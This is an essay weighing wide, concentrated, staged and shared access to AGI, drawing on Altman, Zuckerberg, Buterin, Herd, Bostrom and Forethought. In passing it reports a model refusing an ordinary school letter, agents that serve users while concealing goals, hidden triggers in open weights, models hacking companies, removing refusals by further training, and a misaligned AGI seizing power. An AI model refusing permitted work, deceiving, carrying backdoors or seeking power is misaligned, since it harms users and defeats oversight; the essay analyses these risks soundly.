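Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s, when pumps and appliances took over some of the hardest household work. They expect AI to help people understand a medical bill, care for an ageing parent or start a small business. This reason for wide access does not depend on how access affects who holds power. A woman who uses an AGI to understand her diagnosis is better off even if the company that supplies it becomes more powerful.

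Electricity also shows how access can stall. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains power, largely because companies saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. Federal loans to farmers' cooperatives did much to connect the rest. OpenAI's plan to reach everyone on Earth doesn't include a price or a date.

Meta promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. Zuckerberg says the auction would direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people can pay, so a hedge fund could outbid a patient who wanted the same hour of compute to research her rare disease.

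Zuckerberg also predicts more jobs. He argues that compute will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing work. This is a good reason to think some work would remain for people, but cheap AGI would still hold down their pay.

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025), the AI researcher Colin Raffel suggests that people could keep some economic value if each maintained a model tuned to their own voice, tastes and preferences. An employer could use the model only by working with its owner. The scheme would require protection against theft, and many employers might settle for a cheaper generic model.

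### When no single mistake or ruler decides for everyone

Buterin objects to central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites the Covid pandemic, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. In an earlier essay quoted by Unchained, he complained about plans to save the world by giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely.

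Zuckerberg adds that no single system could be good to everyone, because people want different things. He says one leading model refused to help with a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Such a refusal is an annoyance when there are other models to choose from, but if there were only one, its makers' opinion would affect every school.

Suppose each holder of an AGI has a 10% chance of making a grave mistake. If one holder decides for everyone, there is a 10% chance that everyone suffers. If ten holders each decide for a tenth of the population, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten go wrong is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Spreading the decisions is therefore worthwhile if each mistake harms only the people it was made for, as a foolish law might, but far more dangerous if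 any single mistake can harm everybody, as an engineered disease could.

The mistakes also have to be independent. A billion people who rent the same model share its mistakes, so this calculation should treat them more like one holder than a billion.

The same problem affects Zuckerberg's answer to misalignment. He expects many agents with different owners to keep one another in check, and he argues that billions of people will adopt agents only if the agents serve their interests. Wide adoption would then show that developers had solved misalignment. But people would also adopt an agent that served them well while concealing other goals, because they can judge only what they see. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, doubts that anyone could control such systems. He pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models,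 including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

### Renting leaves power with the provider

The provider of a rented AGI can change it, watch how people use it or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Customers can look for another model when one is withdrawn, but they have no reason to if the provider secretly makes its answers worse. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could do this to some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

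Meta AI's current policies let the company train its systems on nearly every interaction, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), though Meta recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode for personal agents, which he compares to the encryption on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. But WhatsApp can deliver a message without decrypting it, whereas an AI on a company's server has to process what the user writes.

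Special chips can do this processing while hiding the data from the server's owner. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, thinks these chips greatly reduce leaks but warns that attackers often break their security. Computing directly on encrypted data would be safer, but it is still so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model that way could afford to run it at home. Even perfect privacy would not stop a provider from withdrawing the service.

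Competition protects renters better, because a company that spies on a customer or gives her bad advice risks losing her business if she can move to another supplier in an afternoon and take her records with her. But The Decoder notes that Altman promises access without mentioning a range of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still call the result decentralised. Altman does want democratic processes, and not only AI companies, to make the key decisions about AI. The Decoder adds that it is unclear how this would work while those companies spend millions on lobbying.

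Downes, a writer on learning and technology, agrees with Zuckerberg that individuals should have AI but does not trust him to provide it, because he sees Meta's history as one of "consolidation and control". Renting AI could still give people a great deal of new ability, but how much independence they gained would depend on rival suppliers and on laws against secret changes to the AI. Having several suppliers would offer little protection against a government that could give them all the same order.

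### Holding the weights

Advocates of open weights want people to have an AGI that nobody can withdraw. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer also cannot secretly change it or read what they type. Raffel would like people to switch from the large providers to models on their own machines, partly because providers retire versions that users rely on and hide how their systems work.

OpenAI has published the weights of some models, but its plan for universal AGI does not promise open weights. Altman's account of GPT-2, an early language model, helps explain why. OpenAI was nervous about releasing that model's weights, a worry Altman now calls "misplaced". He says the episode nevertheless led to one of the company's most important discoveries, iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. If a model turns out to be dangerous,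 a company can correct or withdraw it on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI and advocates of open weights disagree mainly about this ability to withdraw a model, which OpenAI considers a safety measure and the advocates consider the danger.

Buterin tried to do without the large providers. In April 2026 he reported that a laptop with a powerful graphics chip ran a medium-sized open model at a comfortable speed. The model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt, but repeatedly failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code. He gave that task to Anthropic's Claude, which succeeded at once. A larger open model would not run on the laptop. Buterin concluded that local AI was "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cared about most. For those he would still rent a model, but he would hide his identity and have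 a local model remove private details first.

Having a copy of a model does not guarantee that it is loyal, either. Buterin points out that nearly all open models have public weights but are not fully open source, and that a developer could have trained a hidden trigger into one. Users with a copy could look for the trigger, which renters cannot do, but they might not find it.

People who have a model's weights also depend on whoever trains the next model. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) described as a shift. A year later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. Meta's users had no control over either decision. Raffel worries that as training costs rise, companies will become less willing to give their models away.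 People would keep their old copies, but these would fall further behind.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, with public money, donations and frontier-scale compute, where scientists could do advanced work without joining a private company. He rejects "openness at all costs". His model is the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone when large telecommunications companies had reasons to close them. But anyone can use an existing protocol at almost no cost, whereas each new frontier model costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's own account. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

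### Equal models, unequal compute

Suppose everyone has the same AGI and nobody secretly has a better one. A subscriber pays $20 a month, or $60 a quarter, and the whole fee buys compute. One developer spends $10 billion a quarter on compute. The developer has about 170 million times as much compute as the subscriber, so its AGI could do about 19,000 years of work for every hour that the subscriber's does.

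How much this gap matters depends on the task. In a dispute over a rental deposit, an AGI may find all the good arguments within an hour, and a million more hours would add almost nothing. In drug discovery, AI research or the search for flaws in a country's software, more work keeps producing more results. Equally capable models could therefore make people nearly equal in a small court case but leave them very unequal in a research race.

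Together, a billion subscribers would spend $60 billion a quarter, six times the developer's budget. To match that budget, each would have to give up a sixth of their AGI's working time, or ten minutes in every hour. They might need to give up much less, because a developer uses part of its compute to serve customers. If it kept only a tenth for its own purposes, one minute in every hour would be enough.

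They would also have to divide up the work, because a billion AGIs that each read the same contract would learn no more than one. Somebody must decide what to examine, assign the parts, check the results and act on them. Each subscriber also has a reason to leave this to others, since she benefits from a watchdog whether or not she contributes. Trade unions, newspapers, consumer groups and governments exist partly to solve this problem. People would still need such organisations, though AGI could make them much cheaper to run.

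The subscribers face a further difficulty if they rent from the developer they want to check. Their $60 billion then pays for machines that the developer controls, and the developer could refuse their work or slow it down. To use their advantage, they would need another supplier or data centres of their own.

The advantage could also disappear if the developer used compute more efficiently. Meta's essay raises the possibility that an AI improving itself could get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electrical power. If the developer kept such an improvement to itself, it could match a billion subscribers by spending $600 million a quarter, or 6% of its budget. Zuckerberg proposes that companies like Meta build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" to people's own goals. In this example, a developer that did this could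 still overpower all its customers with the remainder.

### What OpenAI concedes

Altman does not promise that access will always widen. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from the disruption that AI causes. Altman and Pachocki compare it to the seat belts, traffic laws and driving licences that made cars safe enough for widespread use, though licences also keep some people from driving.

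OpenAI accepts that AI development may have to slow down. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep pace. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) also asks governments to consider plans for containing dangerous models and supports "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence.

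Restricting access to AI could concentrate power more than slowing its development would. If OpenAI withheld a new model from customers but kept using it for research, the company could move further ahead of them, especially since it thinks AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Slowing development would hold OpenAI back too, and would not hand the lead to a rival if the slowdown covered all the leading projects.

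Buterin would also accept a pause if milder measures, such as making people legally liable for harm caused by their AI, were not enough. The pause would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Consumer laptops would be exempt. Each signature would apply to every industrial chip or to none, so the bodies could not exempt an army or a favoured company. Governments would have to agree to the scheme beforehand. Buterin regards it as a stopgap because he expects laptops to trail supercomputers by about five years.

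## The argument that AGI is safer in a few hands

If Buterin is right about laptops, ordinary people's machines may eventually do whatever the largest data centres can do now. Some writers on AI risk fear that prospect more than they fear a ruler whom nobody can remove. Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that the fewer people control the first systems of this kind, the better. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

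Herd's argument covers only AI that could threaten humanity's survival, for example by inventing superweapons or quickly building better AI. It also assumes that developers can make such an AI follow instructions, so that somebody controls it. He thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, and that the next generation might too. He does not think concentrated power is safe, and he would prefer a slowdown or a pause.

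### Power that can grow

Herd compares AGI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but someone with an AGI could tell it to design a new weapon or a better AGI. Two people who start with equal systems might therefore have very unequal power a few months later.

Herd argues that balances of power lasted in the past because rulers depended on the people they governed and because no kind of power could quickly create new kinds. He thinks AGI would remove both conditions. He compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. Everyone would be safer if nobody tried to dominate, but the first to use a new weapon might win outright. Even cautious holders of AGI would therefore have a reason to strike early, and the most ruthless would tend to win.

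This conclusion depends on how quickly someone could build new weapons. If it takes years or requires large factories, other people have time to notice and respond. Someone with a powerful AI might also stop people with weaker ones from building such weapons. Herd replies that anyone strong enough to do that could probably overpower those people too, so their AGIs would do little to keep the strongest in check.

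Developers might try to give everyone an AGI that lacks the dangerous knowledge. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) doubts this can work, because a deep understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use". Gene therapy and biological weapons both need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its open model of genomes. Nielsen thinks anyone could almost certainly restore the missing ability by training the model further on their genomes.

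Wide access is also hard to reverse. A government that restricts AGI can open it to the public later, but it cannot recall model weights once they are on millions of computers. Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI. The point of no return may go unrecognised, so he recommends acting early.

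However, the few people who hold AGI may refuse to share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how they could make their rule permanent. Lie detection and surveillance could expose opponents, and AI with unchanging loyalty could replace supporters who might desert. Giving access to too many people, or to too few, could therefore be a mistake that is impossible to correct.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

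In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.

Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not warn his colleagues without spreading the secret, and other physicists would soon work it out anyway. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people who hid them. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom calls this luck, since nobody knew a bomb would be so hard to make before doing the physics.

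Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

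A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

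An AGI in every home could make Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis more relevant by helping people make discoveries and inventions faster and giving them skills that now take a team of specialists. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Only part of his analysis supports keeping AGI in a few hands. He also describes a "safe first strike", in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's weapons by attacking first. That danger comes from a few states with strong reasons to attack, so taking AGI away from the public would not reduce it. Several rival governments with AGI could have the same reasons to attack first. Herd therefore prefers a single holder, or a small cooperating group, to a handful of competitors.

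Critics question how well the urn describes technology. Nielsen would ask how vulnerable the world is, which depends on its institutions. For example, nobody can make a safe match, so most of the more than $300 billion a year that Americans were spending on fire safety in 2014 went toward making buildings and materials safer. Societies could protect buildings against airborne disease in a similar way. Even so, Nielsen worries that superintelligence would find new threats faster than institutions could respond. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

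Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventions do not arrive at random. Each depends on earlier ones, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and identify those that could devastate civilization before anyone invents them. Governments could then restrict a few dangerous tools and leave general-purpose AI alone. But such a map would also help people looking for a weapon, so parts of it would have to stay secret.

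### Watching every holder

The threat of prison won't stop someone who is willing to die. Bostrom concludes that if weapons of mass destruction were easy to make, the world would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

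*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has already cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and how an international market for the technology has helped authoritarian practices spread beyond authoritarian states.

Herd thinks surveillance creates a dilemma for advocates of wide access. If everyone has an AGI that can design superweapons, somebody has to make sure nobody uses it that way. As computers and factories become smaller and more scattered, inspectors would have to watch more and more of what people do. Whoever ran that system would have the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent.

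Keeping AGI in a few hands might delay the need for universal surveillance without removing it. The holders can remain few only if they stop everyone else from building an AGI. As long as building one takes a huge data centre, inspectors can watch the data centres and leave homes alone. But better algorithms let people do the same work with less hardware. If a group of friends could eventually build an AGI on their own computers, stopping them would take almost as much surveillance as if everyone already had one.

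A more limited system might work in the meantime. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the public could still use AI through a central provider that blocks dangerous requests. Medical researchers could use the AI to invent a drug, but it would refuse to design a biological weapon. The provider would need to monitor only what people asked the AI, but it would have the same power over its users as any company that rents out AI, with no competitors to limit that power.

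Bostrom also worries that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use, and showing officials only the information they need, could reduce that danger. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He doesn't decide whether the protection is worth the risk.

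Surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilisation. The worry is reasonable, but his main example is fictional and he doesn't estimate how many people would be radicalised. A surveillance system that caught nearly everyone might still prevent more attacks than it provoked.

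### Would secure power improve a ruler?

If a few people controlled AGI, everyone else's lives would depend on how those few used it. Herd's second claim is that secure power would make most rulers better. He believes that most people, including most of the powerful, wish others more good than harm, and that they behave worst when they feel threatened. A king who lost his throne might lose his life, and his advisers had good reasons to lie to him. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could always ask it for the truth. He could also make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd expects that over decades or centuries such a person would reconsider his beliefs and become kinder.

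Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99%, and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10%. These figures are his own judgements, and he says he could find no better evidence in either direction. They assume that one person already has secure control, so they leave out the harm people might do while fighting for it and the possibility that the AI only appears to obey. Even if he is right, a 1–10% chance of lasting cruelty to everyone would be an enormous risk. He calls control by one person, at most, the best of several bad options.

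Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. Suppose any given ruler has a 5% chance of being truly malevolent. If three people chosen independently decided by majority vote, the chance of a malevolent majority would be about 0.7%. But rulers usually pick their own colleagues, and a malevolent one may pick others like himself.

Larger groups may be better still. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the future would go best with roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders, if they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate covers only the benefits and drawbacks of having people with different moral views in charge. The paper adds that fairness and legitimacy would probably be reasons to spread power further.

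Herd debated his view with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI...* (2026). They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, each strengthening his case against the other's, before publishing their final statements. Both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, or that developers build one that acts on human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagree about what to do if neither option is available.

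cousin_it argues that people have usually fared worse under rulers with more absolute power. He gives the example of King Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well but treated the Congolese, over whom his power was more absolute, horribly. A ruler who did not need his subjects might neglect them, replace them with creatures he liked better, or force his religion or ideology on them. A wise AI would not necessarily restrain him, since rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. cousin_it cites as an example the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way.

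Herd doubts that a superintelligence would accidentally flatter the ruler who owns it. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. That might embarrass some people, but others would happily ask for it.

Power may corrupt because it frees people from the consequences of behaving badly. Most people want to be good, but they also want other things, and they learn restraint partly because others reward kindness and punish cruelty. A ruler who doesn't need anyone's goodwill loses those incentives, and if people are afraid to criticise him, he may not notice that he has changed. Herd and his critics agree that circumstances shape character, but he expects the loss of fear to make rulers kinder, while they expect the loss of accountability to make them worse. Both effects could occur, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

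One reader of the debate doubted that comfort leads to moral progress, because people often reconsider their lives only when something feels wrong, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment might never do so. Herd replied that a ruler need not improve morally, because anyone who cared about others even slightly more than he wished them harm could tell the AI to make their lives better. On that view, a good outcome depends mainly on keeping out the small number of sadists, who Herd believes are overrepresented in positions of power.

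### What history can show

Leopold is a useful example because he ruled both Belgians, who had a parliament, courts and newspapers, and the Congolese, who had no such protection from him. His behaviour at home was a poor guide to how he would treat people who could not resist. But he also wanted the Congo's rubber, and Herd blames the cruelty on greed, so we can't tell from his record whether power or profit mattered more. The difference matters because a ruler with superintelligence could get rubber, or anything like it, without forcing anyone to work.

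The treatment of Native Americans may be a closer parallel, because the United States took their land without needing their labour. People whose work has no value can still have something that powerful people want. Herd expects a superintelligence to produce so much that even 1% of its output would make everyone richer than ever before. cousin_it replies that competing rulers would spend whatever they had on beating one another. Herd's argument is therefore stronger if there is only one ruler than if there are several.

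India had repeated famines under British rule, and cousin_it writes that they stopped with independence. Later food crises, including one in Bihar in 1966–67, were far less severe than the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed millions. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a government facing elections and a free press has to prevent famine. Herd emphasises bad information instead. In the Soviet Union, a party chief in Ryazan promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

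An honest AI could have told Soviet leaders that the plan would fail, but it could not have given them a reason to care about hungry people. Elections and a free press provide both information and a motive. The Indian case therefore supports making rulers accountable more than giving everyone a powerful technology.

Herd's main prediction has no historical test, because no ruler has ever been completely safe or able to do without other people. The rich in stable democracies are probably the nearest comparison, since they live in comfort and can afford good advice. cousin_it argues that people can't be very good by nature, because easily preventable homelessness persists. This evidence is imperfect, since even billionaires have rivals and limited money, but it should lower confidence in a figure as high as 90–99%.

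Even a kind ruler would leave people dependent on his kindness. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that freedom requires not being at another person's mercy, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. Someone who accepts this view would rate the outcomes Herd considers good much lower than he does, no matter how rich everyone became.

### An AGI that obeys

Developers try to align AI with what its designers or users want, but Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that success creates a danger of its own. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, which is close to superintelligence.

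A misaligned AGI might seize power because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one would give power to whoever controls it. A would-be dictator could not rely on an AGI with its own goals but could rely on an obedient one, so the controller's character matters more the better an AGI obeys.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma because developers could align an AGI with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that it would refuse to help one group dominate the rest. Developers could also build systems whose limited goals give them less reason to seek power. But an AGI that obeys only a president and his staff would take other people's interests into account only if the president and staff cared about them.

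Many current techniques seem to reduce one danger and increase the other. To make a model helpful, honest and harmless, developers often have people compare its answers, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to a poisoner. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse him, but he may be able to trick it with a cleverly worded request. If he has the weights, he can remove the refusals with a little more training.

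Keeping an AGI's weights secret makes it much harder for outsiders to misuse the system but does not restrain the developer, whose staff can use the same techniques outsiders would use to make the AGI serve them alone. Restricting access therefore reduces the number of people who could misuse an AGI but leaves those with the most control over it free to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models harder to trick, developing ways to contain systems that cannot be trusted, and above all good governance.

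Alignment research could also hasten the danger. Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much of it speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the risks of takeover and misuse may move in opposite directions, since evidence that a misaligned AGI is unlikely to seize power may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Herd prefers that few groups hold AGI partly because each additional group racing to build superintelligence is another chance for someone to build a badly misaligned one. Without that concern, he would be undecided between concentrating AGI and spreading it. If alignment turns out to be easy, this reason for having few holders weakens, and the risk that those holders will misuse a perfectly obedient system grows.

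### One Western AGI project

A government could put AGI in a few hands by merging the leading companies' work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and power.

Developers who fear losing a race to AGI may neglect safety. Merging Western companies' AGI efforts into one project would end most of the competition among them, though teams inside the project might still compete. But rival companies also have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could limit the worst of the racing without a merger.

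The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could extend the United States' lead and give it more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop.

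A single project would have fewer systems to guard and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than several smaller projects combined. Governments could instead require all companies to meet strict security standards. Forethought concludes that stealing the weights would probably be harder but more tempting, and does not know which effect would be larger.

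Forethought is more confident that a single project would make power more concentrated. No rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its abuses, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be closer to the US government, because a president can give one project far more attention than each of five. People could more easily arrange hidden loyalties and exclusive access, which could help someone stage a coup.

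The project's rules could include checks and balances, and many companies could sell access to its models. But while a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive, a monopoly could abandon these rules once it was strong enough. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably prevent this.

Forethought's best guess is that merging AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain. It lists several ways this could be wrong. For example, only a single project might achieve good enough security, or China might be unable to speed up. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put that chance at 50% and expected a single project to reduce it substantially could accept the same analysis and still favour a merger.

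Such a person would probably value a single project mainly because it could stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project first investigate how difficult alignment is, set measurable signs of progress, and halt if it is not on track. A company with close competitors would find it harder to halt, because they could take the lead if it stopped alone. The proposal works only if the project's leaders are willing to act on bad results and foreign rivals do not force them to continue.

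Forethought disagrees with two arguments that a merger is inevitable: that AGI will become too expensive for several developers, and that one of them will pull far ahead. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, the revenue could support at least two projects. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

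Forethought thinks the way governments design and regulate AGI projects matters more than how many there are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, because safety depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. In one of Forethought's suggested designs, a central project would only train the basic models and test their safety. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access to the public. The project would still have the newest model before anyone else, so someone outside it would need the power to make it share.

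## The argument for staged access and shared control

Some people propose options between giving AGI to everyone and locking it away. Staged access would let defenders use a dangerous new capability first and open it to the public once defences had caught up. Shared control would keep the number of AGI projects small but spread their ownership and oversight among many people and governments. A country could adopt both, because staged access governs who may use an AGI and shared control governs who owns and supervises the company that makes it.

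### Adaptation buffers

Restrictions on AI become less effective over time because AI keeps getting cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government can realistically restrict the frontier, meaning whichever systems are most capable at the time, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, is much harder, because the cost of matching it falls quickly once one developer has reached it. A job that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

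Like Herd, Toner expects that inspectors will have to watch more and more people, and she thinks a permanent ban would also become less effective over time. She compares the situation to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use the newest AI during this time, but many of her examples don't require AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi,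 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for such measures because controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses.

Suppose researchers can tell in January that AI will soon help beginners sabotage water-treatment plants. A leading model gains the ability in April, and a model that anyone can download matches it the following January. The buffer between the warning and the downloadable model is twelve months. If the plants need fifteen months to replace their control software, they will be exposed for three. The gap would close if researchers saw the danger three months sooner, or if developers held back the downloadable model until April.

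Toner supports short delays of this kind. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, because societies have often adapted to new weapons but have no experience of machines more capable than people.

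A buffer is useful only if people know how to use the time to defend themselves. Software companies can repair a flaw once they find it, and masks help against many airborne diseases, but a year's warning of a weapon with no known defence might help very little.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that the developer running a staged release should be a company whose shares people all over the world can buy. In one version, a single "AGI Corp" is listed on a stock exchange in the United States. Its shareholders are private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, and each country's holding might be limited to 20%. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it or impose special taxes on it. In another version, several such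 companies compete, which is closer to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between them.

Bostrom thinks ownership would give powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement. A foreign official whose country owned part of AGI Corp would share in its profits and have some say in its decisions, and so might be less desperate to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom doesn't expect this to persuade China to abandon its own projects at present.

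An owner's voting power would depend on the class of share. In Bostrom's example, three classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while citizens of countries that accept certain rules on AI could buy the other two. Founders might receive some of the shares with 1,000 votes. If 90% of shares were in the lowest class, 9% in the middle one and 1% in the highest, the owners of that 1% would have about 85% of the votes. The owners of the 90% would get most of the profits but less than 8% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, and he would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

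Shareholders with a majority of votes could replace the directors and so stop the company from releasing a model or selling a product they thought harmful. But the host government could still block products, halt the development of more advanced models or forbid sales abroad, whatever the shareholders wanted. It might even keep the best systems from its own citizens. Shareholders also could not vote on every decision if AI were advancing quickly. Bostrom compares the executives in that situation to commanders in the field, whose judgement and values would matter a great deal.

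Bostrom suggests that the company place some of its data centres abroad to discourage the host government from seizing it. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal, so stopping the company would take two-thirds of them rather than any single one. The United States seems unlikely to accept this unless it badly needs the other countries' money or cooperation.

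Bostrom argues that global investment would be fairer than a project owned by the American state, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. Both figures are extremely high, and they don't show who would gain. A poor American would have an equal stake in the national project and almost none under global investment, while a poor Nigerian would have little or nothing in either.

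Bostrom concedes that a project run by the United Nations might include more people. But governments would take years to set one up, and a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would make secrets hard to keep. Company law, by contrast, already exists, and many investors trust it. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence.

Even if shares were open to everyone, someone in Kenya could own part of a company whose best model the American government would not let her use. The government imposed a restriction of that kind in June 2026.

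### Vetted users first

Anthropic began the largest trial of staged access so far on 7 April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The first users included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

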